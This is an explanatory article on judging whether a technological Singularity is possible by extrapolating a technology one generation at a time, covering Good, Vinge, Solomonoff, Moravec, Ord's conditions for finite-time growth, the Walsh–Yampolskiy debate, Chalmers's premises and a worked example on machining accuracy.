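# Extrapolating a technology generation by generation to test for a technological Singularity

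## What does it mean to extrapolate a technology generation by generation?

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or passes so far beyond human understanding, that life afterwards bears little relation to life before. One informal way to judge whether such a point is coming is to take a single technology and ask what its next generation will be, then the one after that, and so on, looking for a step that engineers could never take. If there is such a step, the technology cannot improve without limit, and any forecast that requires it to do so is wrong. Failing to find an impossible step does not prove that there is none.

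The method has no settled name or founding text. *Technological Forecasting*, by steven0461 and weverka on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists trend extrapolation, expert surveys and probabilistic models as ways of predicting technology. It doesn't list the step-by-step method, but it warns that a detailed story about the future, which is similar, can fail at any one of its details.

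### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The best-known account of machines that design their successors comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture to IBM researchers, Good (1959) remarked that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) turned the remark into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

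The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "Singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, used it for the point where "our old models must be discarded", and thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first. Their job was to work out in detail what technology might do, and they found that their "most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable". They were doing something like generation-by-generation extrapolation, which broke down because they could no longer describe what came next, not because they found that nothing could come next.

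Good and Vinge were already talking about different things, and later writers added more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which people can date future inventions.
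- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds that improve minds form a feedback loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and machine intelligence surges until it meets physical limits.
- **Event horizon.** Technology will soon produce something smarter than people, and the future will then be stranger than most fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict it at all, because predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as good.

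In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found the same three main groups. Distinguishing these groups matters because their strong claims conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which allows no such prediction. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because faster designers should shorten the doubling time.

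Someone extrapolating by generations would therefore look for different things in each case. Accelerating change requires a long run of possible generations that arrive on schedule or ahead of it. An intelligence explosion requires a technology that helps to design its own successor, so that generations come faster. Whether ever shorter generations add up to a finite date is a mathematical question. The event horizon view predicts that the forecaster will reach a point where they can't describe any further generations. Good partly conceded this in 1965, when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A forecaster who reaches that point should not record it as a limit of the technology.

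### The procedure

1. Choose a technology and one measure of it, with a unit.
2. Describe today's version and give its value on that measure.
3. Ask what the next version would be if engineers built it with today's tools, including today's version of the technology itself.
4. Suppose that version exists, and ask again.
5. On reaching a step that nobody could take, say exactly what blocks it.

The first step, defining the technology, affects the result more than it seems to. A narrowly defined technology, such as the diamond-tipped lathe, will reach its limits sooner than a broad one, such as every means of shaping solid material. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a new computing technology takes over whenever an old one is exhausted is about the broad kind.

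A generation is one version of the technology, which a better version replaces. Generation time is the calendar time from one to the next. If every generation multiplies the measure by the same factor *g* and takes the same time *τ*, the measure grows exponentially, reaching *gⁿ* times its starting value after *n* generations. Its doubling time is *τ* × ln 2 / ln *g*. If each generation takes two years and doubles the measure, ten generations improve it 1,024-fold in twenty years. If each generation instead takes one year and adds 40%, the doubling time is almost the same, but there are twice as many generations in the same period. The doubling time alone therefore does not determine the number of generations.

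The more usual way of forecasting is to fit one curve to past measurements and extend it. This asks for no knowledge of how anyone will build the next version, and it rests on a record of what people actually managed, failures and delays included. Its weakness is the S-curve, a path that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg gives the standard equation for it:

*X′* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

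Here *X* is the quantity, *X′* its rate of growth, *K* the ceiling and *r* a constant. While *X* is small, the bracket is nearly equal to *K* and growth is nearly exponential. When *X* reaches 1% of the ceiling, its proportional growth rate has dropped by only 1%, far too little to show up in noisy data, but *X* has fewer than seven doublings left. This is why steven0461 and weverka insist that anyone who extends an exponential should also consider every mechanism that might limit the growth.

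Going generation by generation forces the forecaster to consider those mechanisms, since each step needs some account of how it happens. Sandberg defends formal models on similar grounds, saying that they "force us to show our assumptions". But if a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about each generation, independently of the others, the chance of being right about ten in a row is 35%. A long chain of described generations is therefore poor evidence about what the tenth will look like, and is more useful for finding obstacles.

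An obstacle can be a hard stop, after which no further generation is possible whatever the effort, or a slowdown, during which generations still come but take longer or bring smaller gains. If a technology used to double every two years and now doubles every four, it will still pass any fixed target below its ceiling, only later. After a hard stop, it will never pass a target it hasn't already reached. A slowdown is enough to weaken an argument for a Singularity that needs generations to get shorter, but it is compatible with the claim that machines will eventually reach some level.

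Not every obstacle comes from physics. Vinge sketched a future without a Singularity in which the performance of computer hardware begins to level off in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the design work needed for further improvement. The hardware would be very powerful, but nobody could improve it further. The obstacle in this scenario is in step three, making the next version, so a forecaster who checked only the laws of physics would miss it.

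### A worked example: machining accuracy

Machine tools are the lathes, mills and grinders that cut parts to shape. They suit a first trial because they make parts for other machine tools. The measure is accuracy, meaning how far a finished part departs from its design.

Toolmakers have long used one generation of tools to make a more precise one. *The Henry Ford's Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*, a museum catalogue entry, describes a lathe by the English engineer Henry Maudslay that worked to several thousandths of an inch and let his firm make tools to a new standard. Maudslay held that precision starts with a perfectly flat plate, which a workshop can use as a reference to make everything else accurate. According to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020), Maudslay could make such surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Whitworth, an apprentice in Maudslay's workshop,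 later made them a hundred times flatter, and his other products became proportionally more accurate.

Step three here requires a machine to make a part more accurate than its own, which is possible partly because engineers can measure the errors that remain and correct them. Shore's *Fabrication and uses of Ultra-Precision Surfaces* describes how this is done for large mirrors. A diamond-tipped machine first brings the surface to within one or two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the right shape. Laser instruments then map the remaining errors, and a polishing tool spends longer on the high spots until a one-metre surface is within 100 nanometres of the right shape (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). A beam of ions makes the last corrections. Engineers can remove only the errors they can detect, so Shore estimates that the measurements at each stage have to be five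 or ten times more accurate than the shaping process.

A forecaster therefore also has to extrapolate measurement technology, which can lag behind machining. *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology* (Swyt, 1992) reports that by the late 1980s the tightest ordinary machining needed reference measurements accurate to about half a micrometre, while NIST, the US standards institute that supplies them to industry, was still at one micrometre. Producing the next generation of machine tools also takes manual skill, in addition to today's machines. Mitsui Seiki, a Japanese builder of very accurate machine tools, still relies on a good deal of it in production, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Precision and Custom Solutions Showcased at Mitsui Seiki*.

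In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi charted the best achievable accuracy over time and projected it forward for three classes of machining: "normal" (ordinary lathes and mills), "precision" (such as diamond lathes) and "ultraprecision" (mainly removing or depositing atoms). Swyt gives figures for the same three trends in 1980 and 2000. There are two published readings of Taniguchi's chart for 2020, one in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019) and one in *Where Are You on Taniguchi's Chart?* (2009), a column in the trade magazine Production Machining.

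| Class | 1980 (Swyt) | 2000, projected (Swyt) | 2020, projected (Zhang and colleagues) | 2020, projected (Production Machining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,500 nm | 1,000 nm | 200 nm | 100 nm |
| Precision | 75 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm | about 1 nm |
| Ultraprecision | 5 nm | under 1 nm | 0.3 nm | 0.3 nm |

The two readings for 2020 differ by a factor of two in the first row and about five in the second, perhaps because logarithmic charts are hard to read by eye. The readings agree on 0.3 nanometres, the figure that matters most here. Zhang and colleagues judged Taniguchi's projections very close to the state of the art in 2019, especially for ultraprecision work. That looks generous for the middle row. In the same review, they report that diamond cutting achieves a shape accuracy of just under 100 nanometres and a surface roughness of under one nanometre, so whether 5 nanometres is right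 depends on whether "accuracy" means shape or smoothness.

Swyt puts the overall trend at a threefold improvement every ten years. This is exponential improvement with a constant generation time, even though machine tools help to make better machine tools.

We can run the procedure from an error of one micrometre, counting each halving as a generation. At a threefold gain per decade, a halving takes about 6.3 years. Early on, diamond tools replace ordinary cutting, followed by polishing guided by error maps. The tenth halving brings the error to about one nanometre, where engineers remove material in layers of atoms. The twelfth brings it to 0.24 nanometres, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms in a common metal, so a thirteenth would require removing half an atom.

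That is a hard limit. From one micrometre to a quarter of a nanometre is a factor of 4,000, which is fewer than four factors of ten. Normal machining, if it reached one micrometre in 2000 as projected, would reach the limit around 2075. Ultraprecision machining is almost there. Taniguchi's trend line continues smoothly to a tenth of a nanometre and below, so the limit becomes apparent only when we consider what the machine would have to do.

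Even the atomic limit depends on the exact measure. It applies to the position of a face or an edge, but not to roughness, which is an average over a surface. Zhang and colleagues note that the mirrors in the newest chip-printing machines need a roughness of 0.05 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. A surface has about that root-mean-square roughness if it is flat except that one atomic site in twenty stands a quarter of a nanometre high. A forecaster who confused the two measures would wrongly conclude that toolmakers had already passed the atomic limit.

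The speed and cost of machine tools, and the size of the parts they make, have to be examined separately, because they could keep improving after accuracy stops. The best surfaces that Shore describes are accurate to 10 nanometres across a metre. Matching the spacing of atoms over that distance would be a fortyfold improvement, and doing it over ten metres would be harder still. Even after that, toolmakers could keep finding ways to make the same part faster and more cheaply for many more generations.

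## When do ever shorter generations add up to a singularity?

Growth with a constant generation time, like that of machining accuracy, never becomes infinite. In a finite-time singularity, a quantity in a mathematical model exceeds every bound before a fixed date. For this to happen, generations must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

Sandberg lists infinite progress among the meanings of "singularity" but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He compares models that predict it with theories of gravity, which also contain infinities and are still useful away from them. If a growth model reaches infinity at some date, something left out of the model probably takes over before then. The conditions for reaching infinity are still worth working out, because they depend on facts about a technology that a forecaster can investigate.

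### Solomonoff's model

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen once machines as capable as human computer scientists helped make computers cheaper. He estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every four years, and he assumed that this progress goes faster when more computer scientists, human or machine, work on it. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time therefore falls from four years to two.

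Let *c* be the size of the whole community, counting the human part as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI and *a* is a constant. Solomonoff's two equations are:

*c′* = *Rx*  and  (ln *x*)′ = *ac*

The community grows with spending and with what each dollar buys, and the growth rate of *x* is proportional to the size of the community. Setting *a* to (ln 2)/4 reproduces the four-year doubling for a community of constant size 1. Together the equations give:

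*c′* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

When *c* is large, its growth rate is nearly proportional to its square, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. For any positive rate of spending, *c* becomes infinite at a finite time. If a year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community, this happens after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

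Solomonoff's forecast used the 11-year case. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million forty years after he wrote, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations are breaking down, and he concluded only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

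Later writers reduced the argument to a series. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes a version by Yudkowsky in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Their speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then six months, then three, and so on, because each doubling halves the time they need for the next.

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After each generation, the time left until year four equals the length of that generation. The next generation takes half of what is left, so there is always time for another, and all of them finish before year four.

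The assumption soon becomes strange. After twenty doublings, computers are a million times as fast as at the start, and the twenty-first doubling takes one minute. In that minute, someone or something has to design and make the new chips and move the researchers onto them.

### How little speed-up is enough

A singularity does not require each generation to take half as long as the last. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumption that would produce one. He began with the strong assumption that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by some factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the model has a singularity,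 even if people keep working and the computers gradually overtake them.

Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. The singularity still occurred when total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. When total computing power was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential, with no singularity. He was surprised that the boundary between the two outcomes was so low.

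Toby Ord states the finding in terms of generations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose the time for each generation depends only on the speed of the current machines, and the first generation takes two years. If the machines of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, then 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. This singularity arrives earlier than the one at year four because the second generation is four times as fast as the first, rather than twice.

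If the *n*th generation of machines is only *n* times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ten generations take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29, a pace that would surely still seem extraordinary to anyone living through it.

### The standard equation

Most recent models of AI progress leave out separate generations and describe capability as a smooth curve. According to Ord, a common starting point is the equation:

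*dA/dt* = *kAʳ*

Here *A* is some measure of the technology, *dA/dt* is its rate of growth, *k* is a constant, and *r* describes how strongly the level of the technology affects its growth. If *r* is 0, the level has no effect and *A* grows linearly. If *r* is ½, *A* grows as the square of time. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and any *r* above 1 gives a finite-time singularity.

Each doubling of *A* adds twice as much as the last, but *A* grows 2ʳ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long. With *r* = 1, the doublings all take the same time. With *r* = 2, each takes half as long as the last, which gives the series 2, 1, ½, ¼ again. With *r* = 1.1, each takes about 7% less time than the last, and all of them together take 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after 30 years. With *r* = 1.01 it comes after about 290 years,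 and with *r* = 0.9 the doublings get longer and it never comes. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows the same with an exact solution in which the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1 but disappears only at 1 itself.

Any date that comes out of the equation is therefore very sensitive to *r*. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov uses processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a crude measure of AI and supposes that human intelligence is 100 times higher on the same scale. AI then catches up after ten years. From that point AI does the engineering and *r* is 2, so the singularity follows 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov points out that a tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by less than five years. But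 the time between AI catching up and the singularity is 1/(*r* − 1) divided by the growth rate at the start of that period. If *r* were 1.1, the same starting growth rate would lead to a singularity 22 years after AI caught up.

In one derivation of *r*, Ord starts with the economist Charles Jones's model of research, in which two effects hold back progress. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which lowers the exponent on existing technology by β. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, and *r* equals 1 + λ − β. This model has a singularity if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers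 more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Because the equation uses a simple power of *A*, growth in it is either exponential or slower, or else it has a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces *kAʳ* with any positive function *f*(*A*). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by *f*(*A*), and there is a singularity if all these small times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total:

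*t*\* = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*)

For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the total time is infinite. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential. This growth is super-exponential, meaning it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no singularity. Moravec found the same behaviour in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity.

Ord suggests that super-exponential growth without a singularity could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as *A* grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In one of his models, knowledge and technology increase each other, while computing resources grow exponentially and independently. Sandberg doubts that the resources would stay independent, and notes that the model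 would have a singularity if more knowledge also brought in more resources. In smooth models, then, super-exponential growth without a singularity occurs only under a narrow range of assumptions, and small changes to them can rule it out.

### When every generation takes the same time

A smooth equation rests on the hidden assumption that each improvement feeds back into the work at once. Ord illustrates the delay in real feedback with a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well enough, but when AI systems help to build their successors, a step can take months or years.

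Suppose every generation takes the same time, and write *Aₙ* for the capability after *n* generations. The rule for growth becomes:

*Aₙ₊₁* = *Aₙ* + *f*(*Aₙ*)

No choice of *f* can now produce a singularity. Only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite.

Growth can still be enormous. Suppose each generation adds *f*(*A*) = *A*² to *A*, starting from 2. The next four values are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the fifth is over 10 trillion. If each generation takes two years, the five take ten years. For the same *f*, the continuous equation reaches infinity halfway through the first generation.

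This example also shows that doubling times can mislead forecasters. The average doubling time in the first generation is 0.63 of a generation, then 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09. It roughly halves at each step after the first, as in the series that leads to a singularity at year four, so doubling times alone don't distinguish the two cases. In the four-year series, the doublings get shorter because the generations do, whereas here the generations stay the same length and each contains more doublings than the last. Ord therefore argues that forecasters should measure generation time itself. He gets the same result from a smooth equation in which today's growth depends on capability a fixed time earlier. Growth can be super-exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

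### Ord's theorem

In general, both the length of a generation and the size of its gain can change. Ord calls the length of the *n*th generation *Tₙ* and proves that capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times *T₁* + *T₂* + *T₃* + … have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
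- The gains add up without limit, so that capability eventually passes every level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires both that the generation times have a finite sum and that the total gain in capability grow without bound. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability on that date is finite. If the total gain is bounded, capability stays bounded even after infinitely many generations.

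A finite total time and unlimited gains are also enough for a singularity. Let *S* be the sum of all the generation times, and choose any level of capability. Since the gains have no limit, some generation takes capability past that level. That generation finishes before time *S*, because the generations after it also take time. Capability therefore passes every level before *S*.

The theorem is easy to apply when generation times shrink by a simple rule. If the *n*th generation takes 1/2ⁿ years, all the generations together take one year. There is then a singularity at year one, whether capability doubles or grows by a fixed amount each generation. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gains are. The total is finite for times that shrink as 1/*n*², and even for some that shrink only slightly faster than 1/*n*.

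Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/*n* and every generation multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. If *A* starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, *A* has 620 digits after four generations, a little over two years in. Even so, there is never a singularity, because the generation times have an infinite sum. In the second, generation times shrink as 1 divided by *n* to the power 1.01, and the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This case does have a singularity, because the times have a finite sum and the gains do not.

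If the first generation lasts one year, that singularity arrives after about 100.6 years. The total gain is about 69 times the first generation's gain by year 50 and about 516 times by year 100. For most of the century, this is slower than many ordinary technologies. A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor definition of explosive progress, since growth can look unremarkable until just before one, and another process within two years grows beyond anything physically possible without having one.

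### Gains that get smaller

The best-known argument about the sizes of the gains comes from the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh uses "singularity" to mean a machine redesigning itself and becoming exponentially more intelligent, quickly leaving people far behind. This is a weaker requirement than reaching infinity in finite time. He observes that the idea usually assumes each generation is better than the last by a roughly constant factor. AI systems up to 2016 had more often shown diminishing returns, with easy progress at first and great difficulty later. A machine might improve itself infinitely often and still remain below a fixed level. For example, Walsh says that if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, the system will never exceed twice its original intelligence.

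The limit is twice the starting level only if the first gain is half that level, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. A first gain of 10% gives a limit of 1.2 times the starting level, and a first gain of 100% gives a limit of three times. There is a ceiling in every case, so the boundlessness condition fails, and shorter generations only bring the system to its ceiling sooner.

Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that gains can diminish and still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series:

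1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + …

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no limit. A third plus a quarter is more than a half. The next four terms, from a fifth to an eighth, also add up to more than a half, and so do the next eight. Doubling the number of terms each time always gives another group that adds more than a half. So whether shrinking gains have a limited total depends on how fast they shrink.

That is a sound reply to the mathematical argument, but it does little to show that progress would be rapid. A system that follows the harmonic series needs more than 12,000 improvements to reach ten times its starting level and about 272 million to reach twenty times. At one generation a year, this is too slow to be called an explosion, and it would become one only if the generations also shortened fast enough. With generation times of 2, 1, ½ years and so on, Yampolskiy's series leads to a singularity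 at year four and Walsh's does not. Neither Yampolskiy nor Walsh considers generation time in the argument, although the practical importance of the harmonic series depends on it.

Yampolskiy adds that a self-improving system might also get better at finding improvements, so returns need not diminish. He considers this just as possible as diminishing returns, but gives no measurements to support even odds. Walsh's case rests on the experience of human researchers improving AI, which may not carry over to machines that do the research themselves.

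Whether gains have a limit can also depend on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Ord points out that this doesn't affect the test for a singularity, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale do affect it. Suppose engineers measure a system by the average time between its mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. The system isn't infinitely capable, because a better one might still do harder tasks or use less computing power.

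### What happens if generation time has a floor

Of the two conditions, Ord regards the one on generation times as the main obstacle. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better main training run for a model takes months. An AI system could rewrite the software that surrounds it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But the very fast loops change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. AI might shorten all these loops considerably, but each would probably still have a minimum duration above zero.

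This judgement is unproven, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong for anything that involves physical work. Hutter likewise says that modern physics raises severe barriers to idealised machines that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. If there is a minimum time in which anyone can complete a generation, a singularity is impossible, because capability can grow no faster than it would if every generation took that minimum time, and generations of constant length cannot produce a singularity.

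With a floor of a quarter of a year, the doublings in the four-year series take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and then ¼ year each. The table shows capability, as a multiple of its starting level, for this series, for the same series without a floor, and for a technology that keeps doubling every two years.

| End of year | Times halve for ever | Floor of a quarter-year | Always two years |
|---|---|---|---|
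| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 4 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | – | 537 million | 32 |

With the floor, capability at year 4 is 32 times the starting level, which the steady technology reaches at year 10. It then grows sixteenfold every year, reaching 512 times the starting level at year 5. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth would be linear once generations reached the floor.

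The minimum generation length matters a great deal. If it is one day instead of a quarter-year, the halving continues for ten generations, until just before year four, and capability then doubles daily. By the end of year five, capability would have doubled more than 370 times, growing by a factor with over a hundred digits. No physical technology could grow that much, so some limit on capability would have to stop the growth first. A one-day minimum rules out a singularity in the equations, but it does not make the process noticeably gentler for the people who live through it.

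Ord combines the floor with a ceiling and describes an intelligence explosion in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- Phase 0: People do all the research and capability grows exponentially at the familiar rate.
- Phase 1: AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement. Generation time falls, the growth rate rises, and growth is super-exponential.
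- Phase 2: Generation time is at its floor. AI does all the research, and capability grows exponentially again at a much higher rate.
- Phase 3: Capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off, so that phases 2 and 3 together form an S-curve.

He assumes that each generation multiplies capability by the same factor until the ceiling begins to matter, so most of the growth need not happen during the super-exponential phase. In the quarter-year example, phase 1 lasts three and a half years and multiplies capability by only eight. The rest of the growth happens in phase 2, and its size depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were at ten times the starting level, phase 2 would hardly exist, and the explosion would end almost as soon as people noticed it.

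Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the curve would have the same shape, but society would have to deal with a decade's progress every year.

### What measurements over a finite period can show

In the table, the series with a floor and the series without one are identical up to year 3.75. By then four generations have finished, each in half the time of the one before, and capability is 16 times the starting level. Even someone with perfect measurements could not tell at that point which series they were in. Three months later, capability is infinite in the series without a floor and 32 times the starting level in the series with one.

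*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains in its conclusion why better measurements would not solve this. Whether the times have a finite sum and whether the gains have a limit both depend on the whole infinite sequence, so any finite number of generations could be the start of a sequence with or without a singularity. Even a stretch of slow growth does not rule out a singularity, since faster growth later can make up for it.

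Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of a singularity than they appear. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard equation, this acceleration implies an *r* above 1 and so a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows the exponential of 0.05*t*², with *t* in months. It rises more than a thousandfold in the first year but never becomes infinite. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 as some evidence against it, but he warns against treating either as decisive.

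A single growth rate is even less informative. Kendiukhov notes that any growth function can match today's rate if the constant *k* is chosen to fit. The steady exponential growth of processors is therefore compatible with a future singularity or with none. Kendiukhov assumes that AI would take over engineering gradually, and so suggests watching for growth to bend upwards before AI reaches human level. Such a bend would reveal a feedback loop, but phase 1 of Ord's sequence begins with the same bend.

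Near the dividing line between a singularity and no singularity, the differences in generation times are too small to detect in realistic data. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If generation times shrink as 1/*n*, the tenth takes 36.5 days and there is no singularity. If they shrink as 1/*n*^1.01, the tenth takes 35.7 days and the times have a finite sum. No one can date the start and end of an AI generation to within a day, and AI capability is harder to measure than dates are.

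Human population growth shows how long a misleading pattern can last. Several researchers fitted past population to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and Sandberg reports that they considered the fit good. The population stopped following the curve around 1970. The earlier figures were correct, and the growth rate had been rising, but no one could have predicted from the curve alone when the rise would stop.

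Ord recommends looking at how *r* changes, and at how quickly and how far generation time can fall. He also suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. A record of these times would show whether generations are getting shorter. To estimate the shortest possible generation, a forecaster would also need to know which parts of the work take up the time, and how much of that time would remain if the machines doing the research were infinitely fast.

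## What can be concluded from finding no stop?

A forecaster who works through ten generations without meeting an impossible step might conclude that the technology can improve for ever. Written out, the argument is:

1. Engineers can build a better version of today's technology.
2. Whatever version exists, engineers can use it to build a better one.
3. Therefore there is no last version.

This argument has the form of mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The logic is sound, but the second premise covers every generation, and the forecaster has checked only ten. Those ten support the premise only if they were possible for some general reason that applies equally to the eleventh. I. J. Good thought there was such a reason for machine intelligence, and wrote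 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, by "AI+" one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and by "AI++" one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

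1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. A ceiling on intelligence is not a defeater, because it would mean that the systems never had the ability. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People, or the machines themselves, may decide not to build the next system, which a forecaster who looks only for technical obstacles would miss.

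Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

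The third premise contains the induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AIₙ creates each later system AIₙ₊₁, which exceeds AIₙ in intelligence by at least δ. For each step, Chalmers relies on the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

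Chalmers allows a version of the thesis restricted to one type of system and a limited number of generations. If δ is a gain of 10% and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. The forecaster then has to ask only whether there is a stop within the next 49 generations, which is easier to answer than whether there is one anywhere. But 49 generations of two years each would take 98 years, which is a long time to call "within decades". Chalmers gets the faster timing by separately assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

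### What each generation has to pass on

Programmers have built programs that play chess far better than they do. So the first step of an induction about chess succeeded, but there was no second, because a chess program can't write a better chess program. For the series to continue, each generation must be better at building its successor and must pass that ability on.

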